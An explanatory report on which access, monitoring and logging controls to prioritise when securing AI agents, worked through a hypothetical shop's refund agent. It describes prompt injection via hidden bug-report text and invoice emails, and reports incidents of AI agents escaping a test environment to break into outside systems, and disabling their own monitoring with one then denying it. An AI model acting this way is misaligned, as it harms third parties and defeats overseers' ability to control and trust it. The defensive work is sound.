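# Which Monitoring, Access and Logging Controls to Put First When Securing AI Deployments

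## AI deployments, their controls and the shortage of staff

An AI deployment is a language model and everything an organisation connects to it to do a job: written instructions, company data, other programs and the credentials needed to access them. The simplest deployments are chat assistants, which produce text for a person to read. In an AI agent, the language model also chooses and carries out actions through software tools, so a mistake or an attack can alter a record, send a message or move money. Agents also act with delegated authority, keep memories and unfinished plans between steps, and read material from sources the organisation does not control. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these as the reasons securing an agent differs from securing a chatbot.

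Security teams protect AI deployments with controls, which are measures that make a harmful event less likely, less damaging or easier to detect. Published guidance recommends far more controls than most teams have the staff to install. A team therefore has to choose which to install first, and run the deployment without the others until it can add them.

A hypothetical online shop runs a customer-support agent that reads customer records, sends email and issues refunds. The agent handles 2,000 sessions a day, where a session is one customer's conversation from first message to last. In each session it makes about ten tool calls, which are requests to other programs, such as to read a record or send an email. That comes to about 20,000 tool calls a day, or about 7.3 million a year. The shop's two security engineers can spare a total of 60 working days for this agent this year.

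Agents like this one are ordinary. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of these systems, 40% mainly served external customers, 69% retrieved confidential data, and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person stepped in. The customer-facing systems in the interviews required human approval at critical steps, which would presumably include refunds, so the invented agent has more freedom in that respect. The data date from April to November 2025, and many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

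### The parts of a deployment

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's software passes the model one block of text containing the shop's standing instructions, the customer's message and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a request to look up the order. The software makes that call on the model's behalf, using a key that the order system accepts, and adds the result to the block of text. The model rereads the whole block and requests the next step. After about ten rounds, the software has issued the refund and emailed the customer.

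Harm can enter at every part of that loop.

| Part | In the example shop | How harm can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model that the shop rents from an AI company | It misreads a request, invents a fact or pursues its goal in a way nobody intended |
| Instructions | The shop's written rules on refunds and tone | The wording leaves gaps, or the model fails to follow it |
| Data sources | Customer messages, order records, help pages, stored memory | An attacker plants text where the agent will read it |
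| Tools | Order lookup, email, refunds | A faulty or hijacked tool returns false results or hostile instructions |
| Credentials | The keys that the order, email and payment systems accept | A thief uses a key directly, without the agent |
| Users | Customers and support staff | Someone asks for data or money they have no right to |

An instruction such as "never refund more than £100" may not stop an attacker, because the attacker's own instructions can appear in the same block of text. *Agentao* (2026), a paper describing software that enforces rules on agents from outside the model, does not assume that written instructions are a reliable security boundary. A £100 limit inside the payment system is more reliable because it applies whatever text the model receives.

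*Agentao* also lists logs among the things worth protecting, along with files, credentials, memory and the outside services an agent can reach. Logs need protection because attackers who can edit them can hide their other actions.

Much of this work is familiar to security teams. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the ways to attack agent systems, describes a hybrid attack surface that combines model failures with the older weaknesses of software and its supply chain. Restricting a payment key takes the same work whether an agent or a billing program uses it, but hostile text that the model follows as instructions is a newer problem.

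### Four kinds of harm

Most of what can go wrong falls under four headings: stolen credentials, prompt injection, excessive permissions and uninstructed actions.

A credential is a key, token or password that a system accepts as proof of who is calling. Someone who steals the shop's refund key can use it without going through the agent, so none of the rules the shop wrote for the model apply. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide that the Australian Signals Directorate published in May 2026 with five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes how organisations make such thefts possible by leaving keys unchanged, sharing them among several agents or protecting them poorly. The thief's calls are also hard to detect because they arrive under a trusted name, and detectors that look for unusual behaviour may not flag them.

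Prompt injection is text that an attacker places in what a model reads so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. The attacker doesn't need an account or password, only a way to get the agent to read the text. The guide's example is a phishing email that leads an email-monitoring agent to download malware. At the shop, any customer message, web page or tool output could carry such text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey* recommends treating tool outputs as untrusted data for this reason, just like web content.

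An agent has excessive permissions when it can do more than its task requires. Limiting a user or agent to the access its task requires is called least privilege. Unlike theft and injection, excess access can sit unused for years and harm nobody, but it makes every other failure worse. A thief with an unlimited refund key can take far more than one whose key is limited to £100. Excess access can also cause harm by itself. The guide mentions a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. A user could ask that bot an ordinary question and learn something private about a colleague, with no attacker involved.

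An uninstructed action is a significant action that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. In one of the guide's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a reboot. If the shop judged its agent on how fast it closed complaints, the agent might start refunding customers who had only asked a question. In such a case there is no intruder to look for. The agent is using the right key, its permission may be legitimate, and nobody has planted any text.

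These headings overlap in practice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario close to the shop's own, in which an organisation runs an agent that sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The organisation adds another supplier's scheduling component without properly reviewing what it may do, and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker then compromises the component. The agent still relies on the permission checks it passed at start-up, so it can call sensitive account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the agents are poorly isolated from one another, the attacker moves on to those that handle billing and refunds. The attacker got in through a supplier's weakness, which is not one of the four headings, but excessive permissions caused almost all the damage. A team that estimates its losses by kind of harm should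 count such an event once, under the heading that explains most of the loss.

### Access controls, monitoring and logs

Access controls limit what an agent can do. They include permissions, spending limits, human approval before an action, and allowlists, which are lists of the only tools, destinations or actions permitted. Monitoring means people or software watch the agent as it works and raise an alert early enough for someone to act. Logs are stored records that people can use later to reconstruct what happened.

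Suppose a fault leads the shop's agent to pay out 300 wrongful refunds overnight. If the payment system blocks refunds beyond 50 a night, the loss stops at 50 without anyone having to act. If a monitor alerts an engineer after the twentieth refund and the engineer switches the agent off, the loss stops soon after 20. With logs alone, the shop loses all 300, but the next morning it can work out which customers received money, what the agent had read beforehand and whether an outsider was involved.

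A monitor can check tool calls for anything unusual only if the software records them, and the guide warns that tools may operate outside the boundary of what an organisation monitors. The shop can't check its sessions by hand instead, because at its volume, one minute per session would take 33 hours of reading a day.

An alert is useful only if someone can act on it by stopping the agent, revoking its access or isolating it, which is called containment. Many organisations seem unsure that they could do this. ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields, and 56% did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour. At the shop's average pace, an agent makes about 830 tool calls in an hour, so even this group might be too slow to stop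 one that moves money. In the same poll, 11% reported that people intervene only when alerted to a possible problem, which leaves no fallback if the off switch fails.

Even fewer organisations rehearse their response to AI incidents. *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in a later ISACA survey, 71% of organisations had run no exercise for an AI incident and 3% had mature written procedures for one.

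Logs depend on access control. If three agents share one key, the log shows the same name for all of them, and nobody can tell which one issued a refund. Giving each agent its own identity, an account or key that no other agent uses, solves this. Even then a log can mislead. In another of the guide's scenarios, an attacker works through a procurement agent's legitimate identity, and the audit logs look normal, which delays detection. Logs also need protection from the agent itself. The guide describes an update agent with broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both.

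Access controls depend least on the other control families, because they block a forbidden action whether or not anyone is watching. They still depend somewhat on logs, since engineers need to know which permissions an agent uses before they can remove the rest. Organisations also need more than permission settings to explain an incident afterwards. Only 43% of ISACA's respondents had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators.

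Controls also differ in when they apply. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a web guide from the American research organisation RAND, sorts controls into 15 families and marks whether each applies in design, development, deployment or operation. Access control and logging apply in all four phases. Runtime monitoring applies only in deployment and operation, because there is nothing to watch before a system runs. A firm whose agent is already live, like the shop, may therefore have to fix earlier decisions about access and logging before monitoring is much use.

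These dependencies rule out some orders, such as buying a monitor before capturing any tool calls. They leave a great many others open.

### More recommendations than working days

The order in which controls are introduced matters mainly because security teams are short of staff. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), a survey of 16,029 people, found that 33% of organisations lacked the budget to staff their security teams adequately. AI was the skill respondents most often named as missing, at 41%, and 24% said that skills shortages had left parts of their organisation under-secured. However, 34% said their staffing was about right, up from 30% the year before. Among the European professionals in the survey that Mascellino covers, 56% called their teams understaffed and 55% called them underfunded. ISACA and ISC2 both sell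 training and certificates, so they have some interest in reporting a shortage.

Security teams can't count on larger budgets. *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) reports that AI has become the leading driver of new security spending while overall budgets have barely grown. Security teams also can't assume that the people who built an agent have already secured it, because the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security.

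Organisations short of staff face a large volume of advice. The Australian Signals Directorate's guide contains 140 recommendations, counted by bullet point. Of these, 14 cover designing agents, 34 developing them, 23 deploying them and 37 operating them. Another 14 concern future risks, and an appendix lists 18 prerequisites that an organisation should meet before it introduces agents. The guide does not rank the items within its lists, although the surrounding text stresses strict limits on permissions.

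The total somewhat overstates the work because some items repeat. Advice to keep an agent's privileges to a minimum appears in the design list, the operating list and the appendix, and advice to test incident response plans appears twice. The total also includes the guide's design practices, which are mainly for developers. An organization that rents its model, for example, will not be training one in simulated environments.

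Even if the shop's engineers follow only the guide's lists for deploying and operating agents, which are meant for vendors and operators, they have 60 practices to implement in 60 working days. They might write a set of "do-not-do" rules in one day, but a central service that checks identity and authorisation on every request will take longer, plausibly all 60 days. Monitoring all of an agent's operations, which the guide also recommends, is ongoing work with no end date.

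## What incidents and penetration tests show about missing controls

If the same few controls were missing each time a deployment failed, a team that cannot install every recommended control would be sensible to start with those. The evidence comes from incident responders, penetration testers, surveys of breached organisations, and a handful of public incidents. Most of it points towards access control, though the best-known statistic is weaker evidence than it looks.

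### What slows responders down

*Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025), a talk for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarizes the experience of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) team that helps customers handle security incidents. The title slide is dated May 2025, but the copyright notice is for 2026, so the talk may be a year more recent. According to Saul, who manages the team, the fastest responders to AI incidents stood out for better preparation, not for more tools or larger teams. Their preparation covered machine identities, records collected in advance, and decisions about containment.

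A machine identity is an account, key or token used by software rather than a person. AI systems create many of them, and Saul's team finds that they are often missing from the lists responders work from. When an attacker steals one, the victim can't tell what it gives access to, what its normal use looks like or how to revoke it safely. Saul recommends listing every machine identity with its permissions, usual behaviour, business function, human owner and a rehearsed procedure for revoking it. The example shop has only a few keys to list, for orders, email and payments, but finding out what else depends on them is harder. If the agent shares its email key with the program that sends order confirmations, revoking the key also stops the confirmations.

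The second gap is that customers often have no log of what the model read and wrote, which version of the model was running or what steps an agent took. "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist," Saul writes. His method for planning logs starts from business functions and the questions an investigator would ask about each.

Customers tend to improvise in the third area, containment. Stopping an agent halfway through a job can leave corrupted data in other systems, and isolating a database can take down a live service, so the response sometimes does more damage than the attacker. At the shop, for example, if an engineer stops the agent after it has issued a refund but before it has recorded it, the next agent or employee to open the case may pay the customer again. Saul advises teams to write down beforehand the containment options for each component, how each option would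 harm the business, and who has the authority to accept that harm.

Saul doesn't say how many incidents there were, how long responses took or how his team compared customers. The well-prepared customers may also have been better run in other ways. Because he measures success by speed of response, his findings can't show whether these preparations are worth more than a refund limit that prevents the loss. On the other hand, AWS sells security tools, so it has no commercial reason to play down their importance. The advice also suits a small team, since much of the work is making lists and agreeing on decisions, and Saul suggests starting with a single system.

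### What testers could reach

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) describes two such tests, which the paper's IBM Research team carried out in 2025 on proprietary agent products. Most earlier research had covered open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether companies' stricter coding standards and reviews had made proprietary agents safer.

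The first product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. The testers worked on a separate copy of the system and had its source code. They found that an outsider who couldn't change a project's code could file a bug report with instructions that the model would read but a human reviewer would not see. When the project's owner asked the assistant to look at the report, the assistant followed those instructions.

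The product had two safeguards against this, and both failed. The first was human approval, which users couldn't meaningfully give because the text was hidden from them. The developers had treated a request to handle a report as consent to whatever the agent then did. The second was an allowlist of commands, but some of the permitted commands could start other programs, so the testers were able to run their own code. They then connected to a server outside the company and reached storage that held copies of other customers' code.

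The second product was a platform on which customers build their own chatbots. It ran any code a customer supplied, with few restrictions. It did not limit outbound connections, security certificates and details of internal systems were accessible, and files from one session could persist into a later one. The underlying model offered little protection. In one test, it identified a piece of code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway.

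Monitoring did not make up for these gaps. The developers had relied on the logging and monitoring in their existing cloud systems, but the agent's actions came from a trusted internal service and raised no alerts. The systems also didn't always record the agent's internal steps. A team with general security monitoring shouldn't assume that it covers a new agent.

Eykholt and colleagues recommend four controls for every agent deployment:

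- **Sandboxing:** run the agent's code in a sealed environment with minimal permissions and a short list of approved network destinations.
- **Fine-grained access control:** decide whether to allow each tool call according to who is asking, which data it touches and what the task is.
- **Input and output checks:** treat everything that enters or leaves the agent as untrusted.
- **Logging and monitoring:** record the agent's own steps as well as their effects on other systems.

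They do not rank the four controls, but their findings give some reason to put sandboxing first for agents that run code. Neither product restricted outbound connections. Limiting these connections to a short list of approved destinations would have blocked the testers' connection to their own server in both cases, whatever text had led the model to attempt it. The stranger's bug report could still have led the first assistant to propose a faulty repair.

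In February 2026 the team also reviewed the design of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on a user's own computer. It had far more protection than the two products, including allowlists for users, tools and plug-ins. But these rules apply at several levels, and it is hard to tell which takes precedence, so users can easily misconfigure them. A single control, such as a refund limit in the payment system, is easier to verify. OpenClaw's main session also runs outside the sandbox by default, with the user's own privileges, so in theory an attacker who planted instructions could get the agent to switch off its own protections.

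Two products are a tiny sample, and the tests don't measure how often real attackers try any of this. Penetration tests also reveal little about uninstructed actions, since the testers give the instructions. Unlike a survey, though, they show which missing control allowed which step. The shop's agent does not run code, so sandboxing matters less for it than for these products. Its nearest equivalents to sandboxing are a refund limit and a rule that it may email only the customer whose case it is handling.

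### What breach surveys can establish

The best-known statistic about missing controls comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach involving an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper AI access controls. The group contains only about 78 organisations, and the 97% figure does not show that missing access controls caused their breaches.

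The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a critical reading of that edition, states that the share reporting an AI-related breach rose to 21%, and that 92% of the organisations reporting one lacked proper AI access controls. These controls are role-based permissions and a second proof of identity at login, applied to the models themselves.

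Neither percentage means much without a base rate, which is the share of all organisations that lack the same controls. If 92% of organisations everywhere lacked them, then 92% of victims would lack them even if the controls made no difference. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) supplies a rough base rate. Only 40% of all the organisations in the 2026 sample used access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not. Combining these percentages gives approximate numbers of organisations:

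| | AI-related breach | Other breach only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used AI access controls | 10 | 231 | 241 |
| Did not | 116 | 245 | 361 |
| Total | 126 | 476 | 602 |

Taken literally, the figures mean that 4% of organisations with access controls had an AI-related breach, compared with 32% of those without. That would be an eightfold difference, so the base-rate objection does not fully refute the finding.

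The true difference is probably smaller. The 92% figure concerns "proper" controls, while the 40% figure seems to count any controls at all. If 85% of the sample had fallen short of the stricter standard, the rates would be about 11% and 23%, a twofold difference. People whose AI system has just been breached are also more likely to call its controls inadequate, and organisations that restrict access to AI probably take other precautions too. However, organisations that barely use AI have neither AI access controls nor AI breaches, which makes the controls look less useful than they are. The survey also covered only organisations that had suffered some breach, so it offers no comparison with those that hadn't. The data support putting access control early in the order, but they don't show what percentage of risk it removes.

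IBM's 2025 report also warns that its sampling was not scientific, that nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did, and that the sample probably leans towards organisations with mature security programmes. ComplexDiscovery points out that IBM, which sponsors and publishes the study, sells the identity and security products that the findings favour. The survey covers only events that put confidential records at risk, so 300 wrongful refunds paid out by the shop's agent would not count as a breach if nobody's data was exposed.

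Surveys are more informative about where AI breaches begin. According to IBM (2026), the most common causes in 2026 were compromised connections, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%). Both are familiar weaknesses in the software around a model. Prompt injection was less common in the 2025 edition, at 17% of AI incidents, but it appears to be expensive. Breaches involving it cost an average of $5.89 million in 2026, compared with $4.37 million for those involving connected applications and plug-ins, according to ComplexDiscovery. Each average comes from a few dozen organisations at most, so the ranking could easily change from year to year.

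The survey also supports Saul's point about machine identities, at least as a description of common practice. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a summary by an American law firm, reports that 46% of organisations secured machine identities in their AI work. Of those, 36% monitored how the identities behaved, or about 17% of the whole sample. Again, a gap this widespread would appear in most breaches whether or not it caused them.

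Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* draws on much more evidence, with over 31,000 security incidents, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Almost a hundred contributors, such as forensic firms, police forces and insurance brokers, supplied the data, which run from October 2024 to November 2025. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13%, and 48% of breaches involved a third party such as a supplier. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and faulty permissions in their cloud accounts.

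Verizon's main AI findings cover attackers who use AI and employees who paste company data into unapproved AI tools, so they don't establish which controls a hijacked support agent lacked. But they suggest that a team should not neglect software updates in favor of AI controls, since flaws in ordinary software are now the most common way attackers get in.

All of these figures depend on someone noticing and reporting the breach. Insurance claims may give a fuller picture of insured losses, but they too depend on someone noticing the loss. Surveys therefore probably understate the importance of logs, because an organisation that keeps no record of what its agent does may never discover that an attacker has used the agent, and so never appears in the data as a victim without logs.

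### The earliest useful control in four incidents

Individual cases include details that surveys leave out. For each of the four cases below, the table gives the earliest control that would probably have limited the harm, judging in hindsight from public accounts. Three of the four involve OpenAI, which has published accounts of its agents' misconduct. Companies that publish nothing may have had similar incidents.

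| Incident | Kind of harm | Earliest control that would have limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, 2025 | Stolen credentials | Narrow permissions on each token |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Uninstructed action | Approved network destinations only |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Uninstructed action | Approved network destinations only |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Uninstructed action | No agent access to monitoring settings |

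Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its supplier, Salesloft, held tokens that gave the chatbot access to those companies' customer databases on Salesforce. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) describes how attackers obtained the tokens and used them to steal customer data from companies including Google, Cisco and the security company Zscaler.

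The victims could not have prevented the theft, because it happened at their supplier, but they could have limited what each token gave access to. A chatbot that books sales meetings needs to create contacts and perhaps look some up, but it has little need to export a whole database. Shorter-lived tokens would also have helped if the thieves could not renew them. Monitoring would have come into play later, and the misuse would have been harder to detect because the requests carried the credentials of an approved application. The shop is in the same position with any supplier that holds one of its keys.

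The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents began inside OpenAI. In July 2026, during an internal test of what OpenAI's models could do, an agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as SBS's *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* reports. The agent also used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed the intrusion only well after others had contained it.

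That discovery led OpenAI to review its agents' earlier activity, and in mid-August it found another intrusion. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on 18 June an agent entered the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened public and non-public files. It did not need an account or password. *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a timeline based on press reports and OpenAI's own statements, explains that the agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through a publicly accessible channel.

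For OpenAI, the first control in both incidents would have been a strict list of permitted network destinations. If the test environment could not have connected to outside systems, the agent's skill at breaking into them would not have mattered. The list would have to be enforced outside the agent's reach, since at least one of these agents escaped the environment meant to hold it. The victims could have acted earlier, for example by repairing the portal's flaw, keeping non-public files off a public server and cancelling exposed credentials.

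The Medicare timeline also shows that logs and monitoring serve different purposes. OpenAI found the June intrusion two months later, so it must have kept some record of the activity, but nothing had alerted anyone in time to stop it. OpenAI then took almost four weeks to notify the Australian government, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. The notice went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. A written plan for whom to call, like the one Saul recommends for containment decisions, would have taken little effort and might have saved weeks.

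These were research systems with unusual capabilities and freedom, so they are a poor guide to how often a customer-support agent would do anything similar. The shop's agent has three tools and no general internet access. The test environments lacked that control, and the shop will lose it if someone adds a web-browsing tool without a review.

The October 2026 incident happened during work closer to ordinary office tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that two agents had weakened or disabled the systems monitoring them while carrying out internal tasks. One of the agents then denied having done so. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), OpenAI had not established whether the agents were following their instructions too eagerly or tending to avoid oversight.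 The company had also seen several other cases in which agents launched software with monitoring switched off.

A team can choose a control without knowing why the agents changed their monitoring. They were able to change it either because they had permission or because nothing enforced a prohibition. Better detection inside the monitor would not have helped once the monitor was off. Before improving detection, the team should keep the monitor's settings, and the logs it reads, under an account that no agent can use. To catch what that misses, a simple alert should go to someone if records from the shop's agent stop arriving while customers are still writing in.

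## Access controls: which permissions to restrict first

The incidents and tests mostly support putting access controls first. For an agent that issues refunds, though, permission to use the refund tool is a weak control on its own, so the software also has to check whose order it is, how much money is involved and where the money will go.

### One refund, from login to payment

A customer of the example shop wants £35 back for a kettle that arrived broken. Suppose the shop has put a small program, a gateway, between the agent and its tools, and the agent has no other way to reach the order, email and payment systems. The request then goes through these steps:

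1. The customer logs in. The login system tells the gateway which customer this is, so typing someone else's name into the chat changes nothing.
2. The agent proves its identity to the gateway with a key that no other agent holds. The gateway refuses any agent that is not on its list.
3. The gateway issues a credential that works only for this conversation and expires after ten minutes.
4. The model asks to look up the order. The gateway checks that this agent may use the lookup tool and that the order belongs to the customer who logged in.
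5. The model asks for a £35 refund. The gateway checks that this agent may issue refunds, that the order is this customer's, that nobody has refunded it already and that the customer paid at least £35.
6. The gateway compares the amount with the agent's limit of £100. A larger refund would wait for a member of the support staff to approve it.
7. The gateway contacts the payment company, one of the few network destinations it can reach. The money goes back to the card that paid for the kettle.

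The gateway never relies on the model for a fact that affects its decision. The customer's identity comes from the login system, the price from the order record and the £100 limit from a file the agent can't edit. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) makes this a central requirement of ScopeGate, a program that checks agents' payments in a similar way. If the model could add accounts to the list of approved payees, an attacker's text could get it to add the attacker's account and then request a payment to it.

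Small mistakes in these checks can have serious consequences. An early version of ScopeGate refused any amount above the ceiling but let through the special value "not a number", because comparing it with the ceiling never shows it to be larger. The corrected version accepts only a finite number between zero and the ceiling, and refuses the request if the check itself fails.

Standard agent toolkits may not include steps 4 to 6. Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payment company. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular amount or account is allowed. Developers can add such a check. In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain carried out an instruction to redirect payouts to an attacker's account,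 and ScopeGate blocked the same instruction.

### Six controls and what they cost

The table gives a rough number of days each control would take at the shop. These numbers are guesses for an invented business with one agent and three tools.

| Control | Engineers' days, first year | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and separate identities | 3 | None |
| Least privilege | 5 | Unusual requests go to staff |
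| Short-lived credentials | 5 | The agent stops if renewal fails |
| Authorisation at every request | 10 | The rules refuse some legitimate requests |
| Tool and network allowlists | 4 | New tools and suppliers wait for an engineer |
| Approval of irreversible actions | 3, plus support staff's time | Customers wait for large refunds |

Together they take 30 of the 60 available days. The ten days for authorisation cover building a check in front of this agent's three tools; a central service for the whole company would take much longer.

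Saul recommends keeping an inventory of machine identities, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise periodically comparing such a list with the agents that are actually running. Each agent's separate identity has to come from something the agent can't alter. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) ran agents on seL4, a small operating-system core designed for provable security. The core attaches a fixed number to every call, so the payment ledger records which agent made the call even if a hijacked agent gives another agent's name. Separate identities don't stop someone from using a stolen key, and they don't by themselves protect against prompt injection.

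Least privilege means removing the tools an agent does not need and narrowing the ones it does. Removing a tool is quick and blocks every attack that depends on it. Narrowing a tool takes more thought. Alhindi split the functions of a simulated bank so that one agent could approve payments and another could make them, but neither could do both. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe another method, from an X-ray laboratory in Illinois. They recommend replacing separate commands for motors, shutters and detectors with one command that takes an image at a chosen location, and putting the safety limits inside the tool.

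The shop could do the same with a tool that refunds a given order and has no field for the recipient's account, so an attacker's text couldn't redirect the money. The agent could still misuse the permission it keeps, for example by refunding a customer who lies about the kettle.

Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete, and requires fresh ones for high-impact actions. A stolen ten-minute token gives a thief at most ten minutes of access, compared with months for a key that nobody changes. However, a thief who controls the agent's computer can request new tokens. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a gateway that keeps the real keys on a separate machine and adds them to a request only after approving it. The agent's computer then holds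 no long-lived key to steal. Neither measure helps against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent is using a valid credential.

Checking authorisation at every request fixes the weakness in the support-ticket scenario described earlier, where an agent relied on permission checks it had passed at start-up. It also lets the gateway check each request against the particular customer and amount. These checks add little delay. Kodathala's gateway took at most 0.03 milliseconds per decision, while the models took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds to reply. Most of the work is in writing the rules and correcting them when they block legitimate requests. When someone withdraws a permission, the change must also apply to work already under way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", agents that keep running after their supervising agent has stopped.

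The gateway's check works only if the agent can't bypass it. When Kodathala tested two agent programs that kept their built-in file, web and command tools alongside the gateway, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, found a related weakness in four widely used open-source agents, which all controlled access to files at the same privilege level as the code that processed incoming text. A gateway also checks one request at a time, so it can miss a harmful sequence of requests that are each acceptable alone.

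Allowlists keep agents from bypassing the gateway. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from three US agencies aimed mainly at developers of highly capable agents, recommends a strict list of network destinations and a monitored gateway for any necessary traffic. It advises teams to expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. In the July 2026 escape at OpenAI, according to Alhindi, the test environment's only way out was a program for downloading software packages, and the agents escaped through a flaw in it. A flaw in the software that enforces an allowlist can therefore defeat it. An allowlist also can't stop data from leaving through a permitted destination, so the shop still needs its rule on whom the agent may email.

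Human approval suits the few actions that remain risky after these restrictions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always blocks some actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Approval can catch a suspicious request that satisfies every written rule if the approver has enough information and pays attention.

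### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with many rights that uses them on behalf of someone with few. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the original example. A compiler, a program that translates code, was allowed to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user who had no right to change BILL, another file in that directory, asked the compiler to save some output under that name, and the compiler used its own access to overwrite the file.

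An AI agent can reveal data that a user isn't allowed to see when the user asks for it in ordinary language. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who has no access to the personnel database and asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The agent answers because it has access for its administrative work. Similarly, a customer could ask a shop's agent about a neighbour's order.

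Ordinary role-based permissions don't stop a support agent from reading one customer's orders while acting for another, because they attach rights to the account making the request. The order system checks that the agent may read order records, but not which customer the agent is acting for. Tightening the role won't solve the problem, since the agent needs to read every customer's orders at some point in the day. For each request, the gateway has to check that both the agent and the person it is acting for are allowed to make it.

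The second test gets harder when one agent passes work to another. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case where a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user had authorised only reading. The payment system receives a valid credential and pays. It can confirm who is calling, but it cannot detect that the request began as text in an email.

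One remedy is to prevent agents from expanding permissions when they delegate a task. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), an agent can pass on only the user's original permission or a narrower one. Permission to read invoices would then still allow only reading invoices when it reached the finance agent.

Kodathala tested how much checking the user's identity helps, using nine scenarios adapted from an earlier study in which researchers had attacked working agents. Rules about tools and their inputs blocked four of the attacks. Adding a cryptographic signature to each user message, so that the gateway knew who had sent it, blocked all nine. In the other five, an outsider impersonated the agent's owner and asked for things the owner could legitimately request. Rules that ignored identity had to allow those requests from everyone or from no one. Kodathala rebuilt the simpler design for the comparison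 and did not run a competing product, so the result is stronger evidence for the value of identity checks than for a ranking of the systems.

Identity checks protect the shop best when customers use the agent. If planted text hijacks a conversation, the agent can still reach only that customer's orders. The protection is weaker when an employee uses the same agent, because the hijacked agent then acts with the employee's rights. The shop should therefore give staff a separate agent, or at least narrower rights when they use this one.

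Teams of agents can also create the problem even when each agent's permissions look safe on their own. Alhindi built an accounts team of five agents and sent it an email containing a genuine invoice and a hidden request to change the supplier's bank details. The agent that read the email could not change anything at the bank. But in 23 of 40 runs, the request reached a coordinating agent that could, and in 7 of those 23 that agent changed the supplier's account. No money was lost during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

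Alhindi then replaced the email-reading agent with a simple program that extracted the invoice number, order number, total and supplier's name. The note never got through in another 40 runs. This works only when the task needs just a few fixed fields. A support agent has to read what customers write, so the shop must limit what the agent can do after reading it.

### Measured effects on attacks and useful work

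Most of the evidence on permission enforcement comes from one benchmark, *AgentDojo* (2024). It has 97 everyday tasks, such as paying a bill or managing email, and 629 security tests in which the agent encounters an attacker's instructions while working on one of these tasks. It measures how often the attack succeeds and how often the agent completes the user's task.

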